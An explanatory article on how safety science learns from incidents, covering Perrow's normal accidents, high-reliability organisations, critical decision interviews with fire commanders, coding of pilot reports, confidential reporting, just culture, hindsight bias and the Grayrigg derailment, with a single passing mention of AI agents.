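# Learning from incidents and retrospectives: the qualitative methods of safety science and their use in software security and AI

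## What does it mean to learn from an incident?

Learning from incidents means studying unwanted events at work to change how people do the work. *Research and development agenda for learning from incidents* (Margaryan, Littlejohn and Stanton, 2016) reports that the practice began in highly hazardous industries such as energy and spread to manufacturing, construction, transport, aviation, shipping and healthcare. Software engineers have since adopted parts of it for outages and cyberattacks, and AI developers have begun to do the same. Safety science, the field that studies the practice, draws mainly on psychology and engineering.

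An incident is an unwanted event that caused harm or could have, such as a heavy box sliding off a high shelf in a warehouse. An accident is an incident that causes serious harm, as when the box breaks a packer's leg. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but didn't, as when the box lands in an empty aisle. An incident review is any structured inquiry after an incident, formal or informal. A manager who asks the packers what happened and writes down their answers is holding one.

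A retrospective is a team's structured review of work it has done, whether or not there was an incident, as when the packers meet in January to go over the Christmas rush. A debrief, or after-action review, is a guided discussion soon after an event, in which those involved compare what they intended with what happened. After a fire drill, the shift leader might gather everyone in the car park and ask why one exit stayed shut.

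All of these can rely on qualitative methods, which systematically interpret accounts, observations and documents instead of mainly counting events. Watching the packers load the high shelves and asking them why they do it that way is qualitative, while tallying fallen boxes per month is not. Researchers do the same on a larger scale. For *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013), two researchers read the incident reports and written procedures of three Dutch companies. One of them then interviewed people at each company for an hour each, from a senior manager to a representative of the operational staff. The documents showed what the company had formally arranged, and the interviews were meant to show what people did in practice.

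Near misses matter because of an assumption, shared by Drupsteen and most others in the field, that accidents and near misses arise from similar conditions and differ only in which defences happen to work on the day. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose O-ring seals had failed in nine incidents before the explosion of 1986. A precursor is an earlier, smaller event like these that shared conditions with a later serious one.

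### The learning cycle

An investigation can produce a good report from which nobody learns anything. Carroll and Fahlbruch (2011) argue in *The gift of failure* that learning takes both understanding and action. "If no one behaves differently, learning has not occurred", they write, and new behaviour without new understanding will not last once circumstances change. They mention a hospital where separate groups had settled on corrective actions before the official investigation began.

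Most of the literature concerns the analysis of the incident, as OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of occupational safety, points out. Analysis is only one part of the job. Drupsteen and colleagues count eleven steps in four stages. A shorter version has six:

1. Someone reports the event, usually a person who was there, such as a packer, a nurse or a pilot. This takes a reporting channel and some confidence that a report will not bring punishment.
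2. A safety manager selects which reports deserve an investigation and how deep it should go. Many companies investigate every injury they must record, but Safety+Health's *Safety Leadership* describes a shift towards choosing by how bad the outcome could have been. On that rule the box in the empty aisle comes before a cut finger. Some threshold is unavoidable, since, as Cooke warns, a flood of minor reports can exceed the organisation's capacity to investigate.
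3. Investigators establish what happened, how and why. They may be trained specialists, line managers or, after a major accident, an outside body. The "why" requires them to infer causes that go beyond the recorded facts, which is one reason why investigators of the same event can disagree.
4. Investigators and managers draw lessons. They write recommendations, rank them and agree on remediation items, the specific changes that they ask someone to make by some date.
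5. Line managers act, because they control the time and money, and they tell the people whose work will change. Often this amounts to an email or a notice on a board. Some companies hold what they call Toolbox Talks, where a manager leads a team through the lessons and asks what they mean for its own tasks.
6. Safety staff or auditors check the effect. They need to find out whether people made the change and, separately, whether the change did any good.

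Drupsteen and colleagues estimate how much of its "learning potential" an organisation uses by multiplying the share of work done properly at each successive stage of learning from an incident. A company that does each of four stages properly 80% of the time uses 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of its potential. The multiplication is a simplification, because managers can and do issue sensible recommendations after a poor investigation, but it explains why a company with no single terrible stage may still learn little.

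### Fixing the fault and questioning the rule

Two organisations can complete the cycle and still learn different amounts. Chris Argyris, a Harvard scholar of organisations, and Donald Schön distinguished single-loop from double-loop learning. *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982) explains the distinction with a thermostat set to 68 degrees. Switching the heat on and off to hold that temperature is single-loop learning, because it corrects errors without changing the setting. Double-loop learning begins when someone asks whether 68 is the right setting.

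A case from American nuclear power shows how much the resulting changes can differ. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who worked for the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, describes it in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). In September 1977 a faulty relief valve caused a loss of coolant at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and a safety system began to inject water at high pressure. The operators saw pressure rising in one part of the system, the pressurizer, and reduced the injection, although pressure in the reactor core was falling. The plant was running at about nine percent of capacity, and they found and bypassed the valve before the core was damaged.

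Dealing with the valve was the single-loop correction. An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's builder, investigated and saw that operators worried about overfilling the pressurizer, which would keep the reactor out of service for a long time and cost the utility money. He saw that this worry could lead them to deprive the core of cooling, and he proposed warning every plant with this equipment. In Argyris's terms (Perrow does not use them), this was the start of a second loop, because the engineer was questioning which danger operators should guard against first. His memo circulated within the company for months and stalled in the customer service division, which was concerned about interruptions to service. On 28 March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, throttled back the same injection system, and more than half of the core melted.

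The delay would not have surprised Argyris. He argues that an error is easy to correct as long as nobody has to question the objectives behind it and no department will get into trouble. He describes a large newspaper whose top managers competed bitterly and insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would fix this. A year after they got both, some errors were gone, but the harder ones remained and the new system hid them.

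Later writers use the distinction more loosely. Drupsteen and colleagues place double-loop learning in the final, evaluating stage, and connect it with asking whether an action worked as well as whether anyone carried it out. That question is useful, but a company can establish that a new valve works without asking which hazards its operators should worry about most.

### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

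While the memo was circulating, Babcock & Wilcox's training department assured its authors that operators already had instructions not to throttle back the injection in such an accident. The operators at Davis-Besse had done it anyway. Perrow writes in a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, that the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the injection because they had been trained to. The training staff and the operators evidently understood the job differently.

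Safety researchers distinguish work-as-imagined from work-as-done. Work-as-imagined is what people assume, explicitly or not, about how a task should go, and work-as-done is how someone actually does it. *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) traces the idea to French ergonomists writing in 1955. The gap between the two is small when people plan their own day, because they quickly notice when the plan fails and adjust it. It grows when planners write procedures for other people working at another time and place, using information that is late or out of date.

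Every procedure assumes certain staff, equipment and demand, and these conditions rarely stay the same, so Hollnagel rejects the conclusion that the procedure is right and the worker should be made to follow it. Argyris gives the example of air traffic controllers, who can in effect go on strike by following their defined procedures rigorously. Hollnagel wants managers to find out what shapes the work and keep its variation within acceptable limits, rather than rewrite each procedure to match current habits. An incident reviewer who finds that the operator departed from the procedure therefore still has to ask how people do the task on days when nothing goes wrong.

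### From the careless worker to the whole system

For a long time reviewers did stop there. Before Perrow, accident reports routinely named a faulty machine or a lapse by its operator, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. Two months after Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox said at a press conference that the actual cause was the operators' failure to follow correct procedures. Perrow concluded the opposite in *Normal Accidents*: "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in the 2019 essay *High reliability organizations*).

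What gets fixed after an incident depends on who gets blamed. Perrow observes that if the operators were at fault, the owners need only better-trained operators and can leave the plant as it is. AIChE, the American chemical engineers' professional body, similarly advises its members that reviews meant to find a guilty person produce ineffective recommendations.

Investigators therefore began to examine managers and the organisation as well, and later regulators and legislators. The Zeebrugge ferry disaster shows why. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) reproduces an analysis of the disaster by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. It describes how separate people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision could look correct to the person making it, but none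 of these people could see how their decisions would combine.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

If accidents come from whole systems, learning from incidents may be unable to prevent them. Perrow's normal accident theory is pessimistic about systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, as when a chemical plant uses waste heat from one process to warm another. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance spreads quickly and there is little slack to stop it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but coupled loosely enough to keep running when a teacher is missing. Perrow considers nuclear plants both complex and tightly coupled.

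Perrow's model case is Three Mile Island, where four failures occurred. Three of them had happened before, and operators could have easily handled any one of the four alone. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though he accepts that they are rare. He does not count Chernobyl, Bhopal or Challenger as normal accidents because he thinks people made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them.

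Perrow's strongest point is that usual remedies such as extra safeguards can make the problem worse, because they add parts that interact in unforeseen ways. Warnings do not solve it either, because they stand out only after an accident. American utilities were sending the nuclear regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and Perrow doubts that any operator could remember the relevant one in an emergency, or even know which kind of emergency it was. He recommends redesigning, scaling back or abandoning systems that could kill hundreds of people in one accident.

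Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and their colleagues started from the opposite observation, that some organisations run hazardous operations with few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people cannot learn by trial and error because, in the words of a recollection in *Organizing for Reliability*, "the first error was the last trial". The habits they found included a preoccupation with failure, a reluctance to accept simple explanations, and a willingness to let the person with the most expertise decide in a crisis, whatever their rank. The researchers' best argument against the view that disaster is inevitable in such work is that these organisations go for decades without one.

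Nancy Leveson, a systems engineer at MIT, and her colleagues think that both camps have argued past each other. They object that Perrow's categories do not match the accident figures. He puts aircraft and nuclear weapons in his most dangerous quadrant, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He puts mining and manufacturing in safer quadrants, yet both have bad records. The weapons example is weaker than it looks, because the political scientist Scott Sagan collected many near misses, and Leveson and her colleagues concede that one can read his cases as luck or as sound defences. More basically, they object that engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled a design will be, so no industry is confined to one quadrant.

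They argue that the high-reliability school's examples are special cases. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers kept it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and ample distance between aircraft. The researchers watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. The technology was stable and the staff understood nearly all of it, which is true of few competitive companies. Studying organisations chosen for their good records also cannot show that their habits produced those records. Perrow criticises accident investigators for the reverse problem of studying only failures. They find conditions A and B at the wrecked plant but never visit the plants that had A and B and no accident.

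Leveson's other charge against both sides is that they confuse reliability with safety. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified. When its legs unfolded they sent a spurious signal, as engineers expected, and the software interpreted the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. Better or duplicate components would not have prevented the crash. She is also wary of trusting front-line judgement. Operators who ignored procedures have sometimes prevented accidents and frequently caused them, and the information needed to tell the two cases apart usually arrives too late. This seems to me the most serious difficulty for anyone who takes work-as-done as a guide.

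Few studies have tested the theories. Cooke reports one in which Wolf (2001) scored 36 oil refineries for complexity. The more complex refineries spilled hazardous material more often, as Perrow would predict, but complexity did not correlate significantly with the overall rate of injuries and illnesses. Wolf did not measure high-reliability habits, so the results could not show which of the two schools was right.

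Cooke proposes that each school is right about a different size of event. Small incidents will keep occurring in any complex system, but an organisation whose staff report them and act on them can stop some from growing into disasters, and may become highly reliable over time. He supports this with a model, not a trial. His proposal implies that a rise in reported incidents can be a good sign. A low count is harder to interpret, because it may reflect missing reports. In Wolf's data, some of the simpler refineries reported no spills and supplied no injury figures either.

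## How do investigators find out what people saw, knew and did?

Instruments can record when an operator closed a valve, but not what the operator expected to happen next. Investigators have to get that from people, by interviewing them, watching them work or reading what they have written.

### The critical incident technique

Many safety interviews descend from the work of American psychologists who selected aircrew for the Army Air Forces during the Second World War. The boards that dismissed trainee pilots often gave reasons such as poor judgement or an unsuitable temperament, which did not show what the trainee had done in the cockpit. *The critical incident technique* (Flanagan, 1954) proposed collecting descriptions of specific acts instead.

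An incident in this sense is any observable activity complete enough to support conclusions about the person doing it. It can be a success, although safety investigators usually use the word for unwanted events. The word "critical" does not imply an emergency.

Investigators first agree on what the job is for, because otherwise they cannot say whether an act helped or hindered. They then ask people who do or supervise the work for examples of both, rather than for general judgments such as whether the workers are careful. For example, an investigator would ask a warehouse supervisor about the last time a packer made the high shelves safer or more dangerous, what led up to it and exactly what the packer did. Asking for the last time makes it harder for the supervisor to pick the most flattering story.

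The investigators sort the accounts into groups of similar behaviour. Flanagan's rule of thumb was to stop collecting accounts when another hundred added only two or three new kinds of behaviour. The result is a list of the behaviours that matter in the job, which an employer can use to train staff or redesign equipment. *The Critical Incident Technique in Job Behavior Research* also recommends the technique for capturing how employees interpret their own work.

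The technique depends on what people remember and choose to mention, so it favours recent and dramatic events. It also produces far more information about what someone did than about how they understood the situation.

### The critical decision method

Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, describe an extension of the technique that concentrates on that understanding. They call it the critical decision method, and they print the guide that interviewers used with city fire commanders. An interview takes about two hours and goes over one incident several times:

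1. The interviewer and the commander choose the incident. They look for a case, usually from the past three months, that tested the commander's judgement and might have defeated someone with less experience. Mistakes are especially useful.
2. The commander tells the whole story from the alarm onwards. The interviewer interrupts as little as possible, so that the commander decides what belongs in it.
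3. Together they build a timeline of what happened, how long each part took and what the commander could see at the time. Commanders often draw a map as well. The order of events matters more than the clock times, some of which the interviewer may be able to check against the fire department's records.
4. The interviewer returns to each decision point, meaning a moment when someone could have acted differently. The questions are about what the commander noticed, what he wanted to achieve, what else he considered and how sure he was of his information.
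5. The interviewer asks what-if questions, such as how a less experienced officer might have gone wrong.

Their published example is a fire chief who faced an overturned tanker truck, burning on a highway ramp in the morning rush hour. He had never fought a tanker fire, and a second tanker stood about fifty feet behind the first. Klein and MacGregor print the finished narrative and not the interview, so one can only infer which question drew out which detail. Arranged by decision, the narrative looks like this:

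| What the chief saw or heard | What he took it to mean | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Black smoke, some distance from the address he had been given | The dispatcher had the wrong location | Drove towards the smoke |
| A tanker on its side, in flames and ruptured lengthwise | An explosion was less likely than if it had split in half | Helped to get the injured driver away and asked about the load |
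| The driver's answer: a full load of jet fuel | Not recorded | Called for a rescue unit, police to stop traffic, and firefighting foam |
| An intense fire burning straight up | It would not spread much, but other pockets of fuel could explode | Held his crews back until they had protective streams of water |
| A storm sewer exploding behind him | Burning fuel was in the sewers, and he could not supervise both problems | Called another alarm and gave the sewers to the next chief to arrive |

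Investigators hold the interview to learn what is in the middle column. A radio log would show that the chief called for foam, but not that he "breathed a sigh of relief" when he saw how the tanker had ruptured. The table also shows where to ask more. The narrative describes the second tanker as a particular hazard but doesn't explain what the chief decided to do about it, and an interviewer ought to find out on the fourth pass. On the fifth, she might ask what would have happened if the crews had advanced before the water was in place. Klein and MacGregor found such questions useful with wildland firefighters because the answers revealed the expectations behind an action.

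Analysts can turn the interviews into several products. One is a list of cues. Paramedics described the signs that helped them recognise heart attack victims before the standard symptoms appeared, and these became the basis for a training video. Another is a record of how the person's understanding changed. The analyst separates elaborations, where new information makes the goals more specific, from shifts, where the person abandons the old goals for new ones. The exploding sewer fits neither category neatly, because the chief kept his plan for the tanker and passed the new problem to someone else.

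Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco also used the method to study how fire commanders make decisions. They concluded in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* that commanders recognise a situation as typical and go straight to the action that usually suits it. Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making* describes the sample as 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience, each of whom chose one challenging incident. According to the abstract of *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, there was evidence at fewer than 12% of the decision points that a commander had compared two or more options side by side. An incident reviewer who asks "why didn't you choose the other option?" may therefore be asking about a comparison the person never made.

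However, that percentage depends on what commanders could report. Klein and MacGregor acknowledge that experts find it hard to name the cues behind a fast decision, because people are less aware of recognition than of deliberation. A commander who weighed two options for a second or so might also not remember doing so.

They are more confident about memory for the events themselves. They find that people remember incidents well even after a year or more, because the incidents were vivid and people have thought and talked about them since. The tanker fire happened eighteen months before the interview. They also cite eyewitness research that supports going over an event from more than one point of view, which is part of what the timeline does.

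This is reasonable for the sequence of events, which an interviewer can partly check, but weaker for the reasons behind decisions. Thinking and talking about a fire for eighteen months can embellish the story as well as preserve it, and the chief knew when he told it that the tanker had not blown up. He may have described his relief accurately, or his account may have been influenced by hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known. A fire chief leaves little record besides his radio calls, whereas an AI agent leaves a transcript of its steps. Klein and MacGregor report that people were nearly always pleased with the accuracy of the finished accounts. This shows that the analysts had listened carefully, but not that the memories were right.

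When investigators cannot spend two hours on each witness, they can use the shorter version described in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005). The interviewer asks about the most recent problem, drafts a timeline, has the witness correct it and then goes through it step by step with further questions. The correction is worth keeping even in a hurried interview, because it lets the witness object before the investigator settles on an account.

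### Watching normal work

Interviews about incidents leave out days when no incident occurred. Observing people at work covers some of those days and provides the comparison that Perrow found missing from accident investigations.

Airlines do this with line operations safety audits. A trained observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary scheduled flights and notes the hazards the crew meets, the errors they make and how they deal with both. The airline agrees not to discipline anyone for what the observer sees. Notes from many flights show which errors are common and which ones crews usually catch.

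Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who used a rule that an outsider would never learn from the manual. She predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the floors she could see on the buildings. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, pilots would not be taking off until after lunch. Hoffman remarks that a rule like this had great value but would hardly be allowed in a formal procedure. He suggests that researchers who plan to compare practice with the written procedures may want to put off reading them, presumably so that they do not see only what the documents led them to expect.

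People may work more carefully when observed, and serious incidents are too rare to wait for. The observer also sees the forecaster look out of the window without knowing why, so observation usually needs to be combined with interviews. Hoffman's questions for experts include whether they have ever trusted their own judgement when the equipment indicated otherwise, and whether they have found quicker ways to do the job. In answering, people can describe departures from procedure without having to call them violations.

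### Coding accounts into themes

Thirty interviews can fill hundreds of pages. To compare the interviews, researchers code them, which means labelling each passage or account with a category such as "fatigue" or "unclear instruction". This produces a set of themes, often with a count of how many accounts contain each one.

Some researchers derive their categories from the accounts. Woodier (2023), in *Improving Patient Safety by Learning from Near Misses*, used grounded theory, in which early interviews shape the categories and the choice of whom to interview next. He began with aviation, shipping and rail, added nuclear power partway through, and conducted 35 interviews in total. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* reports critical decision interviews with 30 firefighters in the UK and Nigeria. The researchers extracted 41 cues from these interviews and grouped them into five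 types.

Other analysts fix the categories in advance, which Wood and Allford (2025) recommend for comparing many incidents in *Handbook for Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents*. The analyst defines the question, selects the cases, sets up the categories, codes each case and then counts the results. Wood and Allford wrote the handbook partly because engineers seldom learn such techniques, which come from the social sciences.

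*Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* shows the procedure on a large scale. The researchers started with 2,208 voluntary reports that pilots at one European airline filed between 2002 and summer 2019 about their own errors and violations. They removed 464, including 278 that were incomplete or in the wrong category and 113 about other people's errors, which left 1,744.

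They adapted their categories from a classification that the US military uses. It separates the unsafe act, which is the immediate error or rule violation, from the preconditions behind it, such as tiredness. Each report received one unsafe act and as many preconditions as applied. In report 999, a pilot looked out of the window after a pushback, saw that the aircraft was standing still and told the ground crew that the parking brake was set. A ground worker noticed that it wasn't. The procedure required the pilot to check the brake pressure gauge first, so the coder entered "procedure not followed correctly" as the unsafe act, with distraction and fatigue as preconditions. But the pilot had written "I cannot explain why" and had only guessed at those two preconditions.

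One coder, himself an airline pilot, worked through all the reports in 45-minute sessions over twelve weeks. A second coder then independently coded a random tenth of them. Researchers usually measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that they would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 90% of reports and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two coders in the pilot study reached a kappa of 0.95.

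This level of agreement is very high, and it shows that the two coders applied the coding manual consistently, but not that the manual was right. Both coders worked on safety at a major airline, had taken the same kind of training and had settled 14 borderline cases together beforehand, so they could easily have missed the same things. The researchers admit that some reports contained conditions for which they had no category, such as time pressure from outside the company.

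Their early decision to drop the categories for supervision and organisational influence matters more. They did this after a trial on 200 reports because the categories did not suit the material. As a result, the study could record that pilots were tired or distracted, but not whether the managers who drew up the roster had contributed. That may be unavoidable when the only source is a pilot's own report, but a reader who saw just the final counts might conclude that the causes lay with the pilots.

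### Confidential reporting

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports in 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since.

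Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send a report to NASA, with their name and contact details on a separate strip. Experienced aviation staff there read the report and may telephone the reporter with questions, which they could not do if it were anonymous. They then send the strip back to the reporter, remove names and other identifying details from the report, and add the report to a database that anyone can search. When they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or others who can deal with it.

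In return, the FAA promises not to use the report to punish the reporter. If it learns of the violation in some other way, it may still put the violation on record but will normally waive the fine or suspension. To qualify for the waiver, the reporter must have filed within ten days, not acted deliberately and had no violation in the previous five years. The promise does not cover accidents or crimes.

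A database like this can show that a hazard exists, but not how often it occurs. The number of reports is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report, and that share is usually unknown. Suppose an airline has 1,000 incidents one year and its pilots report 10% of them, producing 100 reports. If incidents fall to 800 the next year and pilots report 20%, reports will rise to 160 even though flying has become safer. Comparing industries is also difficult because, as Woodier found, they often define near misses differently.

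The 1,744 European reports may underrepresent poor decisions. About 75% concerned errors of execution, such as a missed step in a procedure, 16% concerned violations, and fewer than 9% concerned poor judgement or decisions. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* gives reasons to doubt that pilots make bad decisions so rarely. In an earlier survey by Sieberichs and Kluge (2017), pilots said they were rather unlikely to report such errors. Haslbeck and colleagues (2015) estimated that incidents from poor decisions, such as landing with less fuel than the law requires, went unreported more often than any other kind.

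Pilots at the airline could choose between a confidential and an ordinary report, and 60% of the reports were confidential. The confidential reports listed an average of 1.76 preconditions each, compared with 1.22 in the ordinary ones, a medium-sized difference by the usual standards. Pilots were also more likely to choose the confidential channel for routine violations, meaning rule-breaking that is common among their colleagues.

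The researchers conclude that confidentiality has a positive effect. They are probably right, but their data cannot show whether pilots say more because they feel protected or choose confidentiality for incidents with more to explain. The study offers some support for the second explanation, because reports of violations included more preconditions than reports of errors (2.00 against 1.46).

A similar caution applies to the study's "risk factors". The odds that a report concerned an error of execution were up to 4.55 times as high if it mentioned inattention. Because every report in the data describes an error or a violation, this figure compares kinds of reported failure. It does not mean that inattention makes an error 4.55 times as likely on a given flight.

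### What status and fear do to an account

In *Learning from Incidents: A Qualitative Study in the Continuing Airworthiness Sector*, Clare and Kourousis (2021) asked aircraft maintenance staff what stops people from reporting. They prepared their questions by reviewing earlier research and holding a focus group, then conducted 34 interviews across eight organisations, with people ranging from an apprentice to maintenance managers. They coded the transcripts in six phases, from rereading them and labelling passages to testing and naming the themes. This produced three main themes and eight smaller ones.

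Embarrassment about a mistake and perceived commercial pressure both affected whether front-line staff reported. The pressure also affected what happened after a report, as some organisations gave investigations too few resources or pushed to close them before anyone had established the causes. Mechanics have little reason to file another report if they hear nothing back about the first, and feedback was uneven. Aircraft manufacturers generally responded to reports, component makers responded less, and the aviation authorities hardly responded at all.

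The study also concludes that a just culture, meaning rules that protect honest mistakes but not reckless acts, raises reporting rates. The interviews are limited evidence for this because they recorded what staff believed about reporting, not how many reports they filed. One question, "How does just culture impact on reporting?", presupposed an effect. The interviewees also still worked for the organisations that had supported the study, so they may have been careful about calling their employer's culture unjust.

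Rank affects accounts in less visible ways. Klein and MacGregor note that experts may avoid disagreeing with each other in public for professional reasons, that organisations tend to treat seniority as expertise, and that the most senior people are often too busy to be interviewed. A group discussion after an incident can therefore settle on the senior person's version even if nobody lies. Interviewing people separately first is a sensible precaution because it puts junior people's accounts on record before the discussion.

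People may also misjudge their own willingness to speak up. In a 2004 NASA survey, about three quarters of commercial pilots said they were highly assertive, but in the European reports, a lack of assertiveness was the precondition most strongly associated with errors of judgement. To protect the writers, the airline's database left out their rank. This anonymity encourages people to report, but it also meant the researchers could not examine whether junior pilots described a lack of assertiveness more often than captains.

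### Just culture and the separation from liability

Fear of blame is strongest in accident investigations, because people may have died and witnesses may face prosecution. International civil aviation deals with this by requiring safety investigations to be separate from any judicial or disciplinary proceedings. The requirement is in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which contains the accident investigation rules set by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Under these rules, the only purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent further accidents. Investigators may not apportion blame or liability, and their authority must be independent.

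The rules also protect certain evidence, including witness statements and cockpit voice recordings. A country may release it for other purposes only if a competent authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to future investigations. In the United States, people suing for damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident as evidence, but they can use facts its investigators collected.

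A just culture applies a similar idea inside a company, where most incidents never reach an outside investigator. It still allows punishment in some cases. European Union law, for example, forbids aviation employers to penalise staff on the basis of an incident report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Software teams later adopted a related practice, the blameless postmortem.

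It is difficult to decide which acts are unacceptable. A common test is to ask whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same thing in the same situation. If most would have, punishing one person will not change much. The test works less well when a whole department takes the same shortcut, because the shortcut may be reckless and still pass.

Critics object that this protection weakens accountability. Bereaved families may want to know who was at fault, not only what the industry has learned, and a company can use confidentiality to shield managers as easily as mechanics. When an employer decides which acts were reckless, its own conduct may also be at issue.

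Defenders reply that the protection covers only what a person tells the safety investigator. Police and regulators can still gather their own evidence of what the person did and bring a case. The European airline did not rely only on voluntary reports, because it could require a pilot to write one when its flight data monitoring revealed an extreme deviation. The researchers excluded 19 such reports because they were not voluntary.

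This reply is convincing where independent records exist and someone will use them. It is less convincing in a maintenance hangar or a hospital ward, where the protected account may be the only evidence and no second inquiry may follow. But removing the protection might not help the families there, since a mechanic who expects prosecution can stay silent. The case for protection is much stronger for near misses, because nobody has been hurt and often only the person who made the mistake knows about it. For deaths and serious injuries, the case depends on whether the separate inquiry into responsibility actually happens.

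## Why do investigators of the same event find different causes?

Two investigators can work from the same interviews and logs and still disagree about why an accident happened. Knowing the outcome affects how they judge the people involved, and each investigator starts with some idea of what counts as a cause.

### Judging decisions after the fact

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on hindsight bias with students in Israel. In the first, each student read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that the British began in 1814 against the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that gave one of the outcomes as the true one, so most of these students received a false ending.

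Students who were not told the ending estimated the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who believed that the British had won estimated it at 57%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind that Fischhoff made, across four events, the reported outcome seemed more likely to people who believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also changed which facts seemed relevant. In one class, students who believed in a British victory rated the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, while those who believed in a Gurka victory rated it 4.1.

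A higher estimate is not necessarily a mistake, because people can learn something about a situation from its outcome. Fischhoff therefore asked a second group of students to answer as if they did not know the ending, and a third group to guess what uninformed students had answered. Neither group managed to ignore the ending, and the average increases were 9.2 and 8.7 points, not significantly smaller than in the first experiment.

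FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat these experiments, two of which failed. The successful one had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending, the one closest to an investigator's job. Researchers have also found hindsight bias in many other settings, so the failures cast more doubt on the size of Fischhoff's effects than on whether the bias exists.

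In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) studied a related error called outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when one knows exactly what the odds were. In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart pain. The operation should add five years to his life, but 8% of patients die from it. Twenty students rated the physician's thinking from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable), and the average was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. When eight students were later asked whether the outcome should count, seven said no. Four of the eight said they had ignored it, but their ratings also showed the bias.

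Students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the story revealed, so Baron and Hershey also used simple gambles, where there is nothing more to know. On a scale from 30 to −30, students rated a man's decision to turn down $200 for an 80% chance of $300 at an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The medical experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and reached the same conclusion.

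Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome can be fair evidence of a bad decision when the person judging it does not know what the decision maker knew. Investigators start in that position, so a crash is a good reason to open an inquiry. Once they have established what someone knew, it is a mistake to keep counting the crash against that person.

Reviewers write that an operator should have noticed a signal because they already know which of many signals mattered. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quotes on the attack on Pearl Harbor, observed that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event. Bernstein et al. (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, see the same reasoning in a trial that followed the L'Aquila earthquake in Italy. The court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. An appeal court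 later acquitted the scientists.

The usual remedy is to reconstruct what was reasonable given what people knew at the time. In a field guide for investigators, Dekker (2017) contrasts treating human error as the conclusion of an investigation with treating it as the starting point. An investigator who starts from the error goes through the events in order, notes what the person could see and was trying to achieve at each moment, and asks why the action made sense to them.

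### A missed inspection

On 23 February 2007 an express train derailed near Grayrigg in north-west England. All nine vehicles left the track, one passenger died and 30 people suffered serious injuries. The train was crossing a set of points, the movable rails that send trains from one track to another. Steel stretcher bars hold these rails the right distance apart, but the bars had failed one after another until a rail moved out of place and forced the wheels off the track.

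*Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) compares three methods of analysis using the official report on this accident. According to the report, an inspection due on 18 February should have detected the damage, but nobody carried it out. The local track section manager had volunteered to do it. He had little time on the track and few staff, so he combined it with his own supervisory inspection and then forgot to inspect the points. The maintenance records wrongly showed the inspection as complete.

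The missed inspection would have looked much more ordinary at the time than it does to a reader who knows about the derailment and sees the inspection as the last chance to save a life. Inspectors had reported no defects at these points on 28 January, 4 February and 11 February, and loosening nuts were hard to spot by eye. The missed inspection still matters, but these facts raise the questions of why the safety of the points depended on one busy man's memory and how much a visual check could have revealed.

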